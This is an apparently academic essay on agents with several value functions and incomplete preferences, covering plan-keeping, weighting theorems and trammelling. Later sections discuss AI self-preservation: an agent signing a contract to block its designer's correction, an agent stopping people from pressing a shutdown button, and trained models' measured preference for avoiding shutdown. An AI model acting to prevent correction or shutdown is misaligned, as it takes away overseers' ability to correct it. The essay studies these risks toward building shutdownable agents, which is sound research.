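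When the set is still too large, the agent can keep a sample of plans, chosen so that for each plan it drops, some plan it keeps is at most a little worse on every function. For the land projects, if "a little" means 50 points, 11 plans can stand in for the 101. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, found that such a method made much larger problems feasible, and that asking the user to state even a few trade-offs between objectives greatly reduced the number of undominated plans. For an agent with several idealizations, however, each stated trade-off settles part of a disagreement that the designer may have had no basis for settling.

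The agent can do even less computation by picking a few weightings, finding the best plan under each by ordinary backward induction, and choosing among the results, as Jaffray suggests. In the tree with five choices, each weighting requires only 341 comparisons. If all the weights are positive, every plan found this way is undominated, but the agent will miss compromises that aren't best under any weighting. The 2014 survey points out that an agent willing to choose its plan at random doesn't need these compromises. For example, if two plans are worth (9, 1) and (1, 9), tossing a coin between them has an expected value of (5, 5), which is better than a guaranteed (4, 4).

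*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses this geometry to search among plans that depend only on the current state. The search moves from one undominated plan to another by changing what the agent does in a single state. With 100 states and five options in each, there are 5¹⁰⁰ such plans, but each has only 400 neighbours to check. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same relation between neighbouring plans in problems where plans are judged by long-run average cost.

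These methods make many problems manageable, but they all need a model of what the agent will face. None of them would help an agent considering the meadow project if it has no idea that the marsh project is coming.

### When the designer corrects the value functions

Keeping to a plan can also conflict with correcting the agent. Suppose after the agent finishes project A, its designer discovers that the idealization behind v1 wrongly assumed the marsh would stay wet all year. After the correction, project B is worth 2 on v1 instead of 15, and still −10 on v2. Both projects together are now worth (−8, 5), so the default rule would not have selected this plan.

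An agent that drops a plan only when every function ranks dropping it higher will still finish B, because the corrected v1 ranks finishing B slightly higher. The designer has removed the reason for the plan without producing a shared verdict against it. If both corrected functions had ranked finishing B lower, the agent would have stopped if it used those functions, but it would have finished B if it still used the ones from when it made the plan.

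Reconsidering everything after each correction has drawbacks too. In this example, the agent would stop at (−10, 15), which is even worse on the corrected v1 than finishing. Repeated corrections can also lead it into a series of losing trades, as in the exchange of the wood for the farm. Petersen's guarantees for DSM don't cover such an agent, although *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* looks for conditions under which an agent can pursue goals capably while remaining willing to shut down as time passes.

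Evaluating whole plans may even give an agent a reason to prevent a correction. Suppose the designer will review the agent's values between the two projects, with a 50% chance of cancelling the second. Starting with A is then worth (−2.5, 10), so the default rule rejects it. But suppose the agent can first sign a contract that makes the second project impossible to cancel, and signing lowers the plan's value by 1 point on each function. Signing and then doing both projects is worth (4, 4). Both functions rank this plan above doing nothing, and if maximality is the second test, it is the only plan the agent may choose.

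An agent that considered one step at a time would refuse to sign, since the contract by itself only lowers the value by one point on each function. If the review had only a 20% chance of cancelling the second project, the planning agent could sign but would not have to, because starting with A would be worth (2, 7), which is worse than (4, 4) on the first function and better on the second. A designer should not count on such conflicts between the functions. Excluding any plan that makes a correction less likely to take effect would be safer, though the agent would miss some gains.

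### Making plans cheaper to keep

The simplest remedy is to package the projects by having the agent wait until both are certain and then start them together. The agent then makes a single decision, which both functions support at that moment, and has no half-finished plan to remember. If project B becomes possible with probability q, packaging is worth 5q on each function. The agent must know that the projects belong together and be able to wait.

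If the agent can't wait, it may be able to start with something reversible. Suppose it can undo project A if B falls through, leaving it 1 point below where it started on each function. The plan is then worth 6q − 1 on both functions, which is positive whenever q is above one in six. But undoing A is a disputed step, because it would take the agent from (−10, 15) to (−1, −1), which v2 ranks much lower. The agent therefore has to include this step in its plan and keep to it.

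| Policy | B follows with 80% chance | B follows with 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Decline each disputed project | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Do A, then B if possible | (2, 7) | (−2.5, 10) |
| Do A, and undo it if B falls through | (3.8, 3.8) | (2, 2) |
| Wait until both are certain | (4, 4) | (2.5, 2.5) |

A release clause lets a plan lapse under stated conditions, such as a change to the value functions. This keeps the agent correctable, but the agent has to treat the clause as another possible interruption. If the chance that the designer will invoke the clause between A and B is more than one in three, v1 ranks starting with A below doing nothing. The clause should also specify what happens to work already done, or a correction could leave the agent at (−10, 15) with no instruction to undo anything.

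Short horizons reduce most of these burdens. An agent that plans two choices at a time, with one two-way chance event between them, has only eight plans to compare, and each plan ends soon. If the 100 land projects alternate between the two kinds, the agent can plan them in pairs and still gain the full 250 on each function. But if all 50 projects like A come first, an agent that plans in blocks of 50 sees only one kind at a time and gains nothing.

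### When planning is worth the cost

An agent that follows the default rule without planning, and whose default is to keep what it has, may miss gains but won't incur losses. Planning is worthwhile for such an agent if offsetting choices come close together, it can identify them in advance, and it will probably be able to finish the plan. With 100 alternating projects and no interruptions, an agent that refuses to plan forgoes 250 points on each function to avoid a temporary loss of only 10. Not planning may be better if the second step is far away, if the designer expects to correct the functions soon, or if the functions nearly agree and each pair of projects would gain only half a point.

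The case for planning is much stronger under maximality, because an agent that forgets what it has given up can trade down from (10, 10) to (1, 1). Keeping a record of past options is a small burden compared with such losses. A designer who doesn't trust the record could return to the default rule. *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2021) studies an agent of this kind, which goes through a list of options and replaces the one it has only if the next is better. It has to remember only its current option, but its final choice can depend on the order of the list. Offered scuba (9, 1), the safari (1, 9) and the lake (4, 4), it would keep whichever came first.

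## Does consistency over time bring back a single ranking of values?

If an agent acts only on shared verdicts, its designer does not have to choose arbitrarily between v1 and v2. But avoiding dominated plans may force the agent to make that choice itself. In the case of the 100 land projects, an agent that used coin tosses to choose under DSM (the rule that excludes plans dominated earlier) ended up strongly favouring one function, and an early toss determined which.

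We can work out the weighting that such an agent appears to have. Suppose it has declined one project like A and accepted another. A fixed weighting fits both choices only if it makes these projects worth exactly 0, which happens when v1 has a weight of 0.6. Each project like B is then worth 5, so an agent with this weighting would accept every one, as DSM requires. If the agent had instead accepted some projects like B and declined others, the matching weight for v1 would have been 0.4. In both cases, nobody watching the series could distinguish the agent from one that had a single value function and tossed a coin whenever it was indifferent.

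### A coin toss that beats a compromise

If two value functions score three plans (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), maximality permits the third plan, although no weighting of the two functions ranks it best. But if the agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between the first two plans, the toss has expected scores of (5, 5) and therefore dominates the third plan.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves the general result that if an agent can choose its plan by lottery, every undominated plan is best under some weighting. We can plot each plan as a point, with its expected value on v1 along one axis and on v2 along the other. A lottery between two plans lies on the straight line between their points, so the plans and lotteries together fill a shape with no dents. An undominated plan lies on the shape's upper right edge, so we can draw a straight line through its point that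 leaves the whole shape on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights.

*A fungibility theorem*, a post on a discussion site, applies the same result to a person torn between aims such as her family's welfare and the survival of civilization. It concludes that she has reason to assign weights to her aims and maximize the weighted total, because otherwise she could get more of some things she values without giving up any others.

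The theorem assumes that each function values a lottery at its expected value and that the agent acts on the verdicts about lotteries that the functions share. Lederman's principle would rule out the second assumption, since neither (10, 0) nor (0, 10) scores higher than (4, 4) on both functions. A designer might also prefer a guaranteed (4, 4) because it leaves neither function at 0. But neither v1 nor v2 includes that preference, so the designer would be adding a value of their own.

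### One weighting for each problem

The theorem allows the weighting to change from one decision problem to the next. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* points out that a rule can pick an undominated plan in every problem without matching any fixed weighting, and gives two examples from bargaining theory. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get.

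Suppose that doing nothing is worth (0, 0) and that an agent uses either rule in two problems.

| Available plans | Plan chosen | Matching weight on v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any lottery between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 0.5 |
| Any lottery between (10, 0) and (0, 40) | (5, 20) | 0.8 |

An agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 would take (0, 40) in the second problem, and one with a fixed weight of 0.8 would take (10, 0) in the first. No single weight leads to both choices in the table. The bargaining rules also don't need a common unit. The second problem could be the first with v2 measured in units a quarter of the size, and the agent tosses a fair coin in both.

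However, an agent that knows it may face either problem can do better. If each has a 50% chance of arising, following the table gives an expected (5, 12.5). Suppose the agent instead plans to take (10, 0) in the first problem and, in the second, a lottery with a 90% chance of (0, 40) and a 10% chance of (10, 0). This plan gives an expected (5.5, 18), which is better on both functions. Following the table is therefore dominated, for the same reason that keeping either land contract was dominated before the county tossed its coin.

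The agent can avoid this by applying its bargaining rule once, to plans that cover both problems. By the theorem, its choices will then match a single weighting across the two. Another commenter makes this point to the first, who replies that the weighting still depends on which problems the agent expects. The Nash rule picks a plan that matches a weight of 0.5 if the first problem has a 90% chance of arising, and 0.8 if it has a 10% chance.

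So the weighting may only describe a choice the agent made on other grounds. The first commenter sees no point in working out the best plan, deriving weights from it and then building a machine that uses the weights to find the same plan again. But the more of its future an agent can foresee and plan for as a whole, the more of its choices have to fit one set of weights.

### When the functions come with different beliefs

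The theorem also becomes more complicated if each value function has its own beliefs. In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about its colour. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27.

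No fixed pair of weights can give both Alice and Bob 27 if the robot applies the weights after seeing the cake. Neither of them cares about the colour, so the robot would have no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. Critch and Russell prove that to avoid dominated plans, the robot must let the weights change. It multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has seen. If the weights start out equal, a red cake shifts them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so Alice gets the whole cake. In effect, the robot settles a bet between them on the colour. If they have the same beliefs, the weights never change.

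This makes sense for two people who each want to bet on what they believe, but less sense for two idealizations of one landowner. If the procedure behind v1 happened to predict rainfall better, the agent would give more and more weight to wild land, even though predicting the weather well is no evidence of being right about how much a marsh matters.

The agreement to bet also resembles the agreement about Mongin's bridge. If Alice and Bob both gave a red cake the probability p, the bet would be worth 30p to her and 30(1 − p) to him. These add up to 30, so they couldn't both reach the 20 that each gets from splitting. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob still disagree after learning each other's opinions, and leave ways of sharing information to future work. Pooling the evidence behind the two idealizations first, as with the bridge, brings back the simple case with fixed weights.

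### Fixing the answer in advance

A designer who expects to end up with a weighting could choose one at the start. Elga considers rules of this kind for probabilities. Under the midpoint rule, a person whose probability for rain ranges from 10% to 80% bets as though it were 45%. She therefore accepts both of Elga's bets and will pay at most $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

Elga presents defenders of imprecise probabilities with a dilemma. Permissive rules let a person refuse both bets, while strict ones such as the midpoint rule undermine the reason for having a range of probabilities. If thin evidence can't support an exact probability, it would be strange for it to support an exact price for the ticket. Lennertz (2022) raises a related question. If a person must always act on one particular probability function from her set, it is unclear in what sense that function is not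 simply her opinion.

Elga first wrote that strict rules make people bet as though they had exact probabilities. In his errata, he accepts a correction from Sarah Moss, who gave an example of someone who follows the midpoint rule but doesn't bet like any rational person with exact probabilities. We can show this with three horses, one of which will win. One forecast gives the first horse an 80% chance and the others 10% each, and two more favour the second and third horses, respectively, in the same way. Each horse's chance ranges from 10% to 80%, so the midpoint is 45%. A person who follows the rule would pay $45 for a $100 ticket on each horse, spending $135 in total to be sure of getting $100.

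An agent that scores each option by the midpoint between its lowest and highest values can also end up with a dominated plan. With two value functions, the midpoint is the average, so the rule weights the functions equally. But with three functions, consider three projects worth (8, −5, −5), (−5, 8, −5) and (−5, −5, 8). Each has a midpoint of 1.5, so the agent accepts all three and ends at (−2, −2, −2), which every function ranks below rejecting them all. A strict rule reliably avoids dominated plans only if it gives each function a fixed weight.

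Elga's dilemma is less troubling for a designer than for a believer, because the designer can choose equal weights without claiming that the landowner's values support them. But the choice is still arbitrary, since what counts as equal depends on the units. If we multiply v2 by 100, the average scores are 745 for project A and −492.5 for project B, so the agent builds the homes and leaves the marsh alone.

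### Letting each choice narrow the set

The agent could drop every function that does not endorse what it has just done, instead of choosing a weighting in advance. Elga calls the version of this rule for probabilities NARROW, and rejects it because an action such as putting on a poncho is not evidence of rain.

This objection is weaker for values. If no further fact shows which idealization is right, an agent that drops v2 ignores no evidence. Some philosophers also think that commitment can create reasons. Ruth Chang, for example, argues that when a person's reasons don't settle which of two options to choose, she can give herself a new reason by committing to one of them. A landowner who cannot rank wild land against housing could commit to wild land and later have a new reason to restore the marsh.

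NARROW also has a practical advantage over DSM, because the agent needs to remember only which functions are left, not every option it has given up.

But commitment in Chang's sense is deliberate, while under NARROW, every act counts as a commitment, even one the agent picked by tossing a coin. The commitment would also be the agent's, not the landowner's. If she has not decided between wild land and housing, it is hard to see how her agent's refusal of one building project could decide for her.

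The narrowing can also be very fast. If the set contains only v1 and v2, declining project A removes v2, and the agent decides everything afterwards by v1 alone. If the set also includes every weighting of the two functions, the narrowing takes only slightly longer. Declining a project like A then removes every weight on v1 below 0.6, and later accepting a similar project leaves only the weight of exactly 0.6. After these two choices the agent has a complete ranking, which it would apply to all later decisions, including unrelated ones.

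### Does the agent merely choose its ranking at the start?

Although DSM never removes a value function, critics worry that an agent following it will behave more and more like one with complete preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

Petersen's first reply, written with Eric Chen, covers agents that know their whole decision tree. It uses Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require, and those the agent actually makes. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water that is equally far away in another direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but it had no preference for hay and could just as well have gone to the water. Similarly, an agent halfway through a plan may look as if it has a complete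 ranking, although DSM permitted other plans when it started. Petersen treats any new tree that follows as a continuation of the first, so the same argument applies.

John Wentworth, one of the critics Petersen was answering, objected that this only moves the trammelling to time zero, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, the agent acts as though its preferences were complete. Wentworth was thinking of an agent that people want to be able to shut down. If it picks a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent might try to stop people from pressing it, and its earlier freedom to pick another plan would not make this less worrying.

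Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and that Thornley's proposal needs further conditions. Petersen also pointed out that one choice doesn't reveal a preference, because an agent with a preferential gap between B and an improved A might take B today and the improved A if offered the same options again.

That answer describes the agent's preferences well, but it is less helpful to the landowner, who has one estate and will see the agent go through the 100 projects once. If the agent finishes at −130 on v2, it doesn't help her that a different coin toss would have put v1 at −130 instead.

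The result also depends on whether the agent can use lotteries. Suppose that after the 100 projects, having declined at least one project like A and accepted another, the agent is offered one more, worth (−9, 12). With a fixed weight of 0.6 on v1, the new project is worth −0.6, so NARROW requires the agent to refuse it. If the agent can only accept or decline whole projects, DSM permits either answer, so the two rules still differ. But suppose the agent could have used a lottery with an 85% chance of accepting the project it declined. That lottery was worth (−8.5, 12.75), which is better than the new project on both functions. DSM then also requires a refusal, as the theorem about weightings would lead us to expect.

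### Options that nobody foresaw

Petersen's argument about permissible plans doesn't work if the agent didn't foresee an option, since it can't have included that option in any plan. Suppose an agent chooses B, worth (15, 0), over A, worth (10, 10), and expects no further choices. It then finds that it can swap B for A−, worth (9, 9). Petersen extends DSM so that the agent never picks an option if it knew that it could have had a better one. The agent must therefore keep B, even though its functions disagree about whether B is better than A−. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling, and proves three results about how much of it can occur in trees without chance events.

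- If the tree turns out to be longer than the agent thought but contains no new outcomes, no trammelling occurs.
- If new outcomes do appear, the choice stays open between options that the agent cannot compare with each other, as long as it ranks no outcome in the tree above any of them.
- If outcomes fall into separate classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but never two from different classes, then at least as many outcomes stay open as there are classes.

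The third result gives the strongest guarantee, but it rarely applies to an agent with several value functions. Scuba is worth (9, 1) and the safari (1, 9), and the traveller cannot compare them. Scuba with an extra $500 is worth (19, 11), which both functions rank above both original holidays. It would therefore have to share a class with each of them, but they cannot share a class with each other. Whenever a large enough improvement to one of two incomparable outcomes makes it better than the other, the outcomes don't divide into classes as the proof requires.

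The second result requires only that preferences be transitive, as shared verdicts always are. But its protection covers only outcomes that nothing else in the tree beats, and only in trees without coin tosses. Petersen suspects that adding chance events would not change the main conclusions, but the offer of (−9, 12) suggests that chance events can matter a good deal for value functions, because an option that no single outcome beats may still lose to a lottery.

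### Agents trained to have gaps

The separate classes suit the agents Petersen had in mind. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length, where a life ends when someone shuts the agent down. Such an agent has no preference between any shorter life and any longer one, and no improvement to either would give it one.

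Thornley argues that these agents need not complete their preferences to protect themselves from money pumps, because they can make a plan and stick to it instead. Some philosophers call sticking to such a plan irrational, but Thornley thinks that matters little to someone building an agent, who only needs the agent to be able to do it. An agent that can do this has one less reason to adopt a single ranking.

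There is some evidence that training can produce such gaps. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tests a reward that shrinks each time an agent chooses the same length of life again. A later paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, uses the method on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On new tasks, Qwen's average probability of choosing the longer life fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models still almost always chose the better of two results when the length was the same.

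The researchers also gave the models a kind of choice not included in the training, in which they could accept a lower score to make a later shutdown more likely. The average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Each prompt posed a single choice, so we can't tell from the results whether gaps would persist over a long series of related choices. The training also works only if the agent can't see which lengths it chose before, but DSM requires the agent to remember what it gave up.

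The need to make the agent useful is a second source of pressure. We can write each option as a pair of numbers, the agent's total earnings if shutdown comes early and its total earnings if shutdown comes late.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Do both lengths agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow or resist shutdown | Allow (1, 3) | Resist (0, 2) | Yes, allow |
| Take money now or invest it | Take (1, 1) | Invest (0, 3) | No |

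Resisting lowers the agent's total by 1 whether the shutdown comes early or late, but raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 90%. An agent that maximized its expected total would resist, because its expected total would be 1.8 instead of 1.2. Thornley's agent ignores the change in probability and allows the shutdown, because that gives a higher total at either length. This is a shared verdict, with the two lengths in place of v1 and v2.

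However, the agent's utilities for different lengths rank investing and taking the money differently, and an agent that left every such choice open would not reliably invest. Thornley therefore adds conditions under which the agent sums its utilities for the different lengths. Investing scores 3 and taking the money scores 2, so the agent invests. The designer sets the exchange rate between lengths by training the agent to be indifferent between particular lotteries.

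Thornley also argues that a competent agent will never be certain that an action rules out any particular length. If so, this sum can rank the options in every choice the agent meets after training, so its preferences are complete over those options, though incomplete in general. The gaps in its preferences still make the agent ignore how its actions change the chance of an early shutdown. The single ranking returns here because the designer builds it in, not because the agent has to avoid money pumps.

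A designer can easily justify valuing a dollar earned before an early shutdown the same as one earned before a late shutdown, but has no similar justification for any particular exchange rate between two idealizations of the landowner.

Benavoli and colleagues also want AI assistants to allow for incomplete human preferences, but they rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at the task, which requires no exchange rate between the two. The same approach to the landowner's values would rank outcomes by v1 and use v2 only to break ties, or the reverse. The agent would then prefer (10, 0) to (9, 1000) if the designer put v1 first, or (0, 10) to (1000, 9) if the designer put v2 first.
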